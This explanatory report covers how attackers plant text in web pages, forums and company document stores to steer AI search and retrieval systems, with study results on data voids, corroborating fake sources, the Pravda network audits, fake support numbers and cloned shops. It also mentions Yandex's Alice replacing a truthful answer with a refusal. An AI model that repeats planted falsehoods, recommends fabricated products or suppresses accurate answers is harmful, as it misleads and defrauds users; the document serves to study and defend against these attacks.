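After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said they were already seeing such posts. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from similar forums. Searches retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. The lower rate probably reflects more varied questions, and it may better indicate what happens when questions aren't closely related.

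The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, while a real attacker would have to use an ordinary search engine to guess which pages agents retrieve. The experiment also leaves out the risk that a moderator removes the comment before an agent retrieves it. However, it makes the attack harder by always placing the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

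Nobody has run the full attack on the commercial agents, since that would mean posting false text on the live web. Gemini Deep Research is somewhat exposed, because 12.1% of its citations pointed to user-generated content. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages in 176 reports. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and newer ones may be less susceptible, although none of the defences Zhang and colleagues tried fully stopped the attack.

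### Data voids

The invented restaurant had to compete with real ones on the same results page, but planted text has little competition in a data void. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd first described data voids in ordinary search engines and listed five ways to exploit them. Guerra and colleagues adapted all five to AI search. The last column of the table below adds comparable business situations.

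| Strategy | What Guerra and colleagues planted | A business counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news: attach a claim to an event before reliable reports exist | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | The first hours of a product recall |
| New terms: coin a phrase and define it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", spaces without sensors or tracking | A new brand or model name |
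| Outdated terms: give an old phrase a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, as claims for pregnant women | A company's former name or a discontinued product |
| Fragmented concepts: rename something familiar | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | A customer's own word for a fault that the manual calls something else |
| Problematic queries: invite a question with a false premise | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | "Why is this supplier hiding its safety record?" |

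Two of the researchers drafted 90 such stories across business, health, law, politics and technology. Their colleagues threw out any that might do harm or that didn't fall into a real void, which left 56. The team published one web page for each story and waited 25 days. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and nearly all of those cited it and repeated its claim.

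The site hosting the page mattered most. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared in any answer, and excluding them, the success rate was 42%. On a domain more than six years old, the planted page appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. Adding statistics, citations and an opening summary, which marketers recommend for AI search, made no detectable difference, but only 10 of the 56 pages lacked them, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Of the five strategies, breaking news worked best and loaded questions worst.

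Sceptical questions made warnings more common but did not reliably keep planted content out of the answers. When a sceptical question brought up planted content, ChatGPT hedged in 54% of its answers. Across all tones and models, 73% of the answers that used or cited planted content gave no warning.

Every question in the study already contained the planted term or premise, as if the person had heard a rumour and wanted to check it. The 31% is therefore weak evidence about general questions, such as what colour aircraft usually are. Questions about a business easily meet this condition, because a customer who types the company's name has supplied the term. If the buyer at the water company asks whether Ostrel Valves has lost its safety certificate, the only page that addresses the question may be the false one, because Ostrel has probably never published a statement that it still holds the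 certificate.

This is why small firms, new products and niche questions resemble data voids even when the web is full of text about their industry. A new product has no independent pages on launch day, and even a well-known company may have none on a narrow question, such as whether a particular valve tolerates hot brine. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that, in a shopping test of about 151 brands, smaller brands were the most likely to be replaced by scam sites in chatbot answers.

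### An invented concept in eight search tools

Liu and colleagues recorded which websites ten AI search tools cite, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of a tool's citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms tied to frequently cited sites. Newcomers faced only low or moderate obstacles on 15 of them.

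Next they published 27 articles on three topics across nine platforms that the tools already favoured. The topics were a concept they had made up, an opinion on a subject people already discussed, and an invented product. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited an article about the concept, but only three had cited one about the opinion, and only three had cited one about the product.

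The gap was wider in the wording of the answers. From the day a tool first cited an article on the topic, 32% of answers about the concept repeated a planted detail, compared with 3.5% for the opinion and 4.7% for the product.

The product was as new to the web as the concept, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. Questions about the concept began by asking what it was, which only the planted articles could answer. But questions about the product asked whether it suited a need, how it compared with rivals and whether to buy it, and many real pages discuss such choices. Whether a void exists seems to depend on the question as well as the name, though Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

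Planting text also worked for topics other than the invented concept. Liu and colleagues made up ten more, including products, foods and places, and published only three posts about each. Nine of the ten turned up in at least one tool, and 29% of the 2,100 answers repeated a planted detail.

The choice of platform again mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a site the tools often cited always appeared before the matching article on a site they rarely cited. The best-performing of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations a week after 40 posts. Germain's personal website did far better with one page. It may have had more standing with search engines, and nobody else had written about its topic, journalists eating hot dogs.

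### When an agent endorses what it finds

A direct recommendation is harder for a customer to ignore than a product that appears seventh in a list. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted pages lead models to make such recommendations. They wrote 44 tasks in health, finance, law and consumer technology and gave them to 13 models. Each task asked for advice that could include recommending a named product or service.

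Chen and colleagues' software always placed the planted material in the search results for the main query, so their results estimate Pr[M given E] rather than Pr[M]. Their test was also stricter than Zhang and colleagues', because the model had to recommend the attacker's choice. They tested five kinds of attack in six variants, because they tried hidden text both as instructions and as false facts.

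| What the attacker plants | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions for the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A claim in the search snippet that the page itself doesn't contain | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
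| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

False facts worked better than commands, even though both were hidden in the same places on the same pages. This fits the distinction between grooming and prompt manipulation, because these models had largely learned to ignore commands in web pages, but a search agent has to get its facts from the pages it retrieves.

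Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that appeared to agree, and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single institutional page made no real difference, nor did the page's position in the results. A false report about Ostrel would therefore gain little from ten copies of the same news page, but a good deal from a forum thread and a trade-association notice that seemed to confirm it.

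Posting more articles can still help an attacker, apparently by making a tool more likely to find one. When Liu and colleagues put between one and 20 articles on the same site, using a different invented topic for each amount, citations rose from 24 to 128. Sources that look independent help at a later stage, by making the tool more likely to treat the claim as true.

The choice of model affected the outcome more than anything else. Overall, attacks succeeded between 0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Cheaper models could be much more vulnerable than others from the same developer. Attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 6.4% on GPT-5.4-nano compared with 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini. A company that picks the cheapest model for a search assistant may unknowingly choose one that is easier to manipulate.

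Low scores on this test did not carry over to every kind of recommendation. A smaller experiment used ten questions about which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an AI assistant. When three planted sources agreed on a fabricated add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and supplied the install command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten times. However, in eight of ten cases with no planted sources, it denied that OpenClaw, or the kind of add-on requested, was real. A model that rejects unfamiliar names protects buyers from fake products, but it also puts real products at a disadvantage if few people have written about them.

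### A company's own document store

An assistant that retrieves only from a store of the company's own documents is beyond the reach of a Reddit post.

But more people can often write to such a store than its owner thinks. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which concerns an assistant for computer operations staff, lists wikis with many editors, shared folders of repair instructions and software that automatically indexes support tickets. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds documents imported from third parties. Customers write support tickets and suppliers write product sheets, so outside text can enter without anyone breaking in. An employee with a grudge can also edit a page.

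Most later work on these attacks builds on an early experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). A planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and must then lead the model to the false answer, so the researchers wrote a separate part of each passage for each purpose. With five planted passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 test questions.

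The 2.7 million figure makes the attack sound more surprising than it was, because the system retrieved only five passages for each question and about 96% of those were planted. The model rarely received a genuine passage, so the experiment is stronger evidence that attackers can manipulate search results than that models favor false passages over true ones. Korn (2026) makes this criticism in *Architecture Matters* and tests a harder case, with one planted document per question and ten documents retrieved.

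Korn's planted text said that many sources gave an outdated answer and that the latest data confirmed a different one. In a plain system, which retrieves once and answers once, this worked on 82% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. In the most resistant design, where the model wrote small programs to search and compare everything on the topic, it worked on 24%. All the designs used GPT-5-mini. A third design had ten copies of the model debate the documents, but it failed to answer 41% of questions even without planted text.

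Korn used questions that Wikipedia can answer, so the model may have learned some of the correct answers in training, which it could compare with the planted text. It would have no such knowledge of a hotel group's cancellation terms.

The claim that older sources are out of date is a particular problem for companies, because real policies change and a good assistant should follow the newest one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a test on building rules in which the assistant repeated fabricated amendment notices in every case, as confidently as it gave correct answers. The paper recommends treating the right to add documents as a privileged role. The system it tested also extracted descriptions from each document during indexing, and these could still reach the model after a filter had removed the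 document's own passages. A company with a similar system may have to rebuild its index after deleting a forged policy.

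## Russia's Pravda network and the dispute over whether it changes chatbot answers

In the retrieval experiments, researchers planted the text themselves. The Pravda network is the largest suspected case of someone doing this outside an experiment. Researchers agree that the network exists and publishes on an enormous scale, but they disagree about whether it changes what chatbots tell people. Their figures look incompatible. One audit found that chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in 5% of their answers, and another found 71%.

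The disagreement matters even to companies that never ask a chatbot about Ukraine, because these audits test whether text planted by someone else changes the answers of commercial models. The largest audit covers nearly 90,000 answers.

### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), the network started two months after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and publishes in at least 46 languages. Counts of its websites range from 150 to more than 190, the higher figure being one that *TildeOpen LLM* cites from Viginum. Some sites are named after politicians or institutions,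 such as Trump, Macron or NATO.

The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an estimate based on ASP's finding that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day. ASP thought this was probably too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, later found up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024. ISD's figure for 2024 comes to only 2.2 million articles over the year, so the two organisations disagree about that year, though not about the general scale.

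Very few people read any of this. Most of the network's pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to The Decoder.

### Intent and effect

Somebody pays for the Pravda network to publish thousands of articles a day that almost nobody reads, which fits ASP's view that the sites are meant for machines. That view also fits a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference that more varied material has more influence on the training of future AI. But NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had linked Dougan to a different network, whose 167 sites included fake American newspapers such as the "Boston Times". His remark therefore shows that people in Russian propaganda think about training data, but it doesn't establish what Pravda's operators want.

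Another possible explanation is that the network's operators publish millions of articles to impress a sponsor, whether or not a machine ever reads them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues, points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

Researchers have also tried to infer intent from how websites are set up, with mixed results. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This is a separate Russian operation, which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the EU has sanctioned. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 98% of the pages the three researchers audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text.

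*Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that a standard WordPress plugin automatically adds the setting Demos treated as a strong sign of targeting. The setting lets search engines show as much of a page's text as they like. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), a news article about the Demos report, has the same setting in its code. The objection is sound, and it applies to any attempt to prove grooming from ordinary search settings.

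Proof that the network's operators intend to influence chatbots would not establish that they succeed. NewsGuard made the strongest claim about the network's effect, that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" (quoted in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*), but the audit behind that claim tested 15 stories. DFRLab found many thousands of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, but their presence in that archive does not show that chatbots repeat their content.

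### How one audit found 33% and another 5%

For that audit, which NewsGuard published in March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, about the 15 false stories. Pravda sites had spread the stories between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%. Those percentages match 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, so each chatbot probably received three questions per story.

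NewsGuard's audits typically use an innocent question, a leading one that assumes the story is true, and a malign one from somebody who wants help spreading it. A single average over all three combines results for curious readers with results for propagandists. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to reporters at the Swiss newspaper NZZ that merely agreeing with the falsehood in the question counted as a failure, and it declined to release its full list.

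Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They wrote or borrowed 13 questions in English:

- five adapted from the NewsGuard audit
- three about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked
- five about claims so specific, down to names and places, that nobody had publicly debunked them.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each question four times, from both Manchester and Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

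The gap is striking because the two audits took place within about two months of each other and shared several chatbots and some questions. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that simply repeated it. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not much. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* breaks down the 570 answers NewsGuard collected in a June 2024 audit of the Dougan network. NewsGuard counted 152 that stated the falsehood outright and 29 that repeated it with a disclaimer, for a headline rate of 31.75%. Leaving out the answers with disclaimers would have lowered the rate to 26.7%. If the 2025 audit was similar, the wording of the questions and the six extra chatbots must account for much more of the gap than the counting rule does.

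The false answers behind the 5% figure were also unevenly spread across the chatbots. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21. Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, which must therefore have linked to the network in close to a third of its 104 answers. An auditor who counted only links would have missed most of the errors.

### The audits of 2026

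Later audits used newer models and, in two cases, far more questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a study they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They think earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it relied on a few questions and manual grading. Their software generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine. They asked five models 6,000 of these questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers, or roughly three per model for each question. Less than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the share was lower for questions based on news reports.

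Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) looked at sources instead. For *LLM grooming, measured*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, they collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews.

The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites' disinformation risk. GDI researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them.

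| Audit | What the questions were about | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda sites, ten chatbots | Answer repeats the false story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, ten of them narrow, four chatbots | Answer supports the claim; answer links to Pravda | 5%; 8% |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned operation other than Pravda, five models | Answer serves the operation's aim | 16.6% |
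| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids, two models | Answer repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% Claude; 71% Mistral |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | A national election, four assistants | Answer cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian; 9.8% in English; 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news on Ukraine, five models | Answer aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

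Much of the difference between these results comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately targeted gaps in coverage, so its 70% doesn't measure how often ordinary users ask about them. Greene and Shapiro sampled broadly, which gives little information about any particular gap. Results can also vary by topic when the auditor stays the same. NewsGuard's test of Australian election falsehoods in May 2025 produced a rate of 16.6%, half its Pravda figure, according to flyingpenguin.

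### Repeating, citing and endorsing

GDI's headline figure of 70% is less alarming than it first appears because it includes answers that repeat a claim without endorsing it. For example, an answer counts even if it attributes the claim to the Russian Ministry of Defence and warns that nobody has confirmed it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%. As a share of all 128 answers from each model, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude, rates that are still bad but well below 70%.

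One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media had reported that it had, but according to GDI it had not. Claude repeated the Russian claim, named its sources and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers fell into four categories. It either found no evidence of a takeover, attributed the claim to the ministry with a warning, attributed it without one, or stated the takeover as fact. Someone who asked only once could therefore have concluded that the model was careful or that it was unreliable.

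A citation is an even poorer guide to whether an answer is false. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers in their study were generally factual, although the assistants rarely identified the cited outlets as state-affiliated. Their 34.6% figure measures exposure to Russian state sources, not the rate of misinformation. Counting links can also miss exposure. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the text of each answer to work out where the claims came from.

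Of the 3,000 answers in the Demos study, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and a further 30.9% engaged with its claims without flagging the source. About 52% refuted the claims outright, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The failure rate is therefore about one in six or nearly half, depending on whether the 30.9% is included. In one of the worst cases, InternetUA reports, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about senior Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, using the sanctioned foundation as its source.

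Other answers are hard to categorize. For Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025), journalists asked ChatGPT in Latvian whether Latvia had been justified in demolishing Riga's Soviet-era Victory Monument. It replied that the answer depended on whether one took a historical, legal, political or emotional view. A Latvian official might consider that a concession to the Kremlin, while a historian might consider it a fair description of a divided country.

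### Language and model

The same assistants cited hostile-state sources almost nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian in answers about the same election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also checked Sweden's 2026 election and found a rate of 20.9% in Russian, so the pattern isn't limited to Latvia. They think Latvia's Russian-language media made it worse there, though.

Smaller tests show a similar split in what the answers claim. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, the Russian company Yandex's assistant, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. It once generated a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre, then overwrote it with a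 refusal before the user could see it. The overwriting looks like a rule Yandex imposed, and planted web pages can't explain it.

An October 2025 audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) complicates this picture. ISD tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources or pro-Kremlin narratives in 18% of answers. According to Riddle, the language of the question made only a marginal difference, but the topic mattered a lot. ISD found twice as many citations of state-attributed sources on peace talks as on Ukrainian refugees. Both results can be right if ISD's five languages all have plenty of independent reporting for a search tool to find. Russian is unusual because the state controls so much of what people publish in it.

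No model performed best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions. A company that picks a model by one of these measures could get one that does poorly on the others.

AI companies often object that auditors test the wrong product. OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had used a model that has since been retired and was available only through its API, the interface that developers use, never in the public ChatGPT. Mistral made a similar distinction between its raw models and its ready-made assistant. These are fair points about what the public sees, but the hotel group's booking chatbot would typically run on a model from an API, perhaps one that nobody has updated for a year, without the extra checks that AI companies add to their own apps.

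### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think their results count against grooming. If Pravda had successfully groomed the chatbots, they argue, its links should turn up across all kinds of questions. Of the 34 links, 20 came from the five very specific questions (12.5% of the answers to that group) and 14 from the five NewsGuard questions (about 9%). The three widely debunked claims, which had plenty of good coverage, produced none. The chatbots apparently cited Pravda because searches on the other topics returned little else.

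Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the models were making things up. But they found no invented web addresses, and several chatbots supported the same false claims, which would be an odd coincidence if each had invented its answer.

Their argument wrongly treats grooming and data voids as competing explanations. Grooming is something people do, and those who do it through search would expect to succeed mainly in data voids, the parts of the web where good sources are missing. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, presents the voids as gaps that propaganda exploits, and Riddle likewise sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings. GDI goes further and argues that adversaries can create the gaps. Reputable outlets did not report the capture of Volnoye because it had not happened, so whoever invented it faced almost no competing coverage. Guerra and colleagues created similar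 gaps with their invented stories.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody could create a data void on purpose. They doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while operators looking for voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument about the operators' intent but a weaker one about their results, because a network that posts thousands of articles a day in dozens of languages will fill some voids even if nobody planned it.

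The Latvian results fit neither explanation well. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, so an exclusion list that removed every Pravda site would have left the other 99% in place. Most of those were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void can't be the reason. Exposure didn't rise before the election either, though a campaign might have caused it to. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way AI tools retrieve sources. A tool that treats a large state broadcaster as an ordinary news site can cite it without any grooming.

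There is little evidence that Pravda changes chatbot answers on well-covered subjects, but there is good evidence that its pages sometimes get into answers on obscure ones. On those subjects, it matters little to the person reading the answer whether the model was groomed or the chatbot used Pravda's pages because it found few other sources.

This evidence doesn't show whether or how the network affects models' weights. Most of these audits tested tools that search the web as they answer, and flyingpenguin rightly objects that the Demos test can't distinguish claims the model retrieved from claims it learned in training. Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media remains the better evidence on that question.

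### What a business can infer from the averages

A chatbot can repeat planted claims rarely on average but often on obscure topics. Suppose people ask it 1,000 questions, 950 on well-covered subjects and 50 that fall into data voids. If it repeats planted claims in 1% of its answers to the first group and 70% of its answers to the second, it gives about 45 bad answers, an overall rate of about 4.5%. An auditor could truthfully report that the chatbot rarely repeats planted claims, even though almost four in five of the bad answers come from the 5% of questions that fall into data voids.

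Most questions about a small company belong in that second group. A buyer's question about whether Ostrel Valves has lost its safety certificate is much closer to GDI's question about Volnoye than to a typical question about the war, so Greene and Shapiro's "under 10%" shouldn't reassure Ostrel much.

Ostrel's situation is only partly comparable to Ukraine's. Pravda has far more resources than a spiteful competitor and has had years to publish. But AI developers are watching for it. OpenAI told Euronews that it has teams dedicated to disrupting suspected covert influence operations, and a source familiar with Anthropic described similar work there. Probably no one at either company is watching for false claims about valves. The audits may therefore understate how easily a commercial falsehood would affect a chatbot's answers, though nobody has measured the difference.

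A company with customers who speak different languages also can't assume that a good answer in English means a good one in other languages. The problem isn't limited to Russian or to propaganda. When Greene and Shapiro worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test answers about voter eligibility and voting procedures in the 2026 US election, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. A hotel group that checks what ChatGPT tells English-speaking guests learns little about what it tells Spanish-speaking guests. A single check in either language can also mislead, as Mistral's eight answers about one village show.

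## Fake support numbers, scam shops and paid-for recommendations

Researchers have asked chatbots thousands of questions to test them on Russian propaganda, but most of the evidence on commercial grooming comes from individual cases. Reporters and security companies have found fake support lines, cloned shops and non-existent products in AI answers. They rarely learned who had planted the material, and only one of the cases below involves a named customer and a sum of money.

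### A call to the wrong cruise line

Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one highlighted in the AI Overview, the AI-written summary shown with some search results. The person who answered knew the shuttles' prices and stops, and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared on his card the next day, so he cancelled it and got them reversed, according to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025).

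The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research company Near Media, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney's cruises and for Princess, a Carnival line. Google said it had acted on several of the examples and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had used seemed to have been taken down since, and that ChatGPT's answers can take time to update.

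A similar report from India involves a company with no phone support. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, who called a number from an AI Overview. The supposed support agent asked the customer to share their screen and accept a payment request. The customer ended the call and later learned that Instamart offers support only by chat, which means a fake phone number for the company has no real one to compete with.

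### Planted numbers and ordinary mistakes

A wrong number in an AI answer doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because a model can also pick up an old number or make one up. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven models on 178 questions about brands. Techlicious reports that the security company Netcraft asked for the websites of 50 brands in July 2025 and got a wrong address about a third of the time. Some of these errors may lead people to scammers.

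Planting leaves other signs. A model that invents a number has no reason to invent the same one for Royal Caribbean, Disney and Princess, and a researcher can often find the pages that carry it. Four security companies have reported evidence of this kind:

| Report | What scammers planted, and where | AI systems that repeated it | Documented loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFox, July 2025 | PDFs with false contact details on university and government sites, with copies on Goodreads and Pastebin | Gemini and Copilot discussed, but no answer quoted | None |
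| Aurascape, December 2025 | False Emirates and British Airways numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube and Yelp | Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews | None |
| Graphika, undated | A false Apple Pay support number in PDFs on 14 sites, most likely hacked | A search engine's AI Overview | None |
| Vigilance Security, September 2026 | False contact details for well-known brands on government, university and social media sites | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews | Callers overcharged, but no named victim or total |

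These companies sell security or monitoring services and gain from alarming their readers, so outside checks matter. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* described the same method more than four months before Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign of this kind. ZeroFox found that scammers had put dozens of PDFs with false contact details on the University of Michigan's shared drive within a single day.

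The trick is much older than chatbots. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces the Apple Pay number through near-identical scams back to November 2016. Some of the people the scam reaches are trying to report a fraud they have already suffered, so they are in a hurry to talk to someone.

Under its rules, Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its domain, which helps explain why scammers like university websites. A scammer's PDF on a university's drive starts with the reputation of the university's other pages. Aurascape adds that the planted documents are often written as a question and answer, which a model can quote with little change.

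When Gizmodo tried to reproduce Aurascape's findings, it did not get a fake number. Perplexity had given Aurascape a fake support number for Emirates, but its answer to Gizmodo included a warning that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies and directed the reporter to the airline's website. Gizmodo saw this as a sign that AI companies were paying attention. The different result could also mean that answers vary between attempts. Aurascape had also seen assistants give the right number while drawing on pages that contained a scam number.

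### 374 brands and two closed reports

Vigilance Security's researchers named the campaign Dark Sourcery, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. Their detection system found attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo, but that figure doesn't show how many of those brands had a false support number appear in an AI answer.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how the call centres offer to do what the customer wants, such as changing a flight, but charge far more than the airline does. This is harder to notice than simple card theft. A customer who gets the new ticket may never realise that they called the wrong company, or may blame the airline for the fee, which could be one reason so few losses come to light.

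The scammers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers. Spam filters miss these numbers, but models still recognize them. Thousands of new posts appear every day, and AI tools can keep using archived copies after a site has deleted the original.

The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies, to Google and to OpenAI. Most of the companies that responded said that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem was not theirs. Google ruled the report "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary.

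Google has a point, because a bug bounty pays for flaws in software and its spam team seems better placed to handle a poisoned search result. OpenAI's reason is weaker, because an error that is hard to reproduce can still reach a lot of people. Suppose a chatbot gives a scammer's number for an airline in one answer out of 20. A tester who asks ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it, but if 10,000 customers ask, about 500 will get the scammer's number.

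### Cloned shops

Scammers can also copy a whole shop. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to clones of two British retailers, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. The article gives no figures for victims or total losses.

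Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. Next absorbed the brand, and the official website disappeared. People kept searching for the bags, and the clones filled the data void left by the insolvency. A company that buys a brand and switches off its website may create the same problem for itself. But Dunelm still has a website and an app, so a missing official site can't be the whole explanation.

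Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT, but nothing in the case shows this. A shop created only this year is much more likely to have reached the answer through a web search, and its owner may have built it just to rank well on Google.

The same doubt applies to the largest test of scam shops so far, whose overall results Landymore relays from The Verge. In November 2026 a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It counted sites that impersonated a real retailer, posed as a defunct one or sold knockoffs. These sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

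Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, about 90 out of every 1,000 answers showed a risky site and about 51 recommended one. ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of the answers where it showed a risky site. On the same assumption, the other two must have done so in only about 3% of theirs. Gemini showed the fewest risky sites but probably rarely warned shoppers about them.

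Questions about regional websites were among the most likely to bring up a risky site. Many brands have no separate shop for, say, Denmark, so the only page that seems to answer the question may be a fake. The Podqi figures measure how often shoppers encounter scam sites in AI answers, not how many of those sites were designed for AI tools.

### A wristband that did not exist

Scammers want customers' card details, but much of the paid trade in AI recommendations simply aims to get a client's product onto a list.

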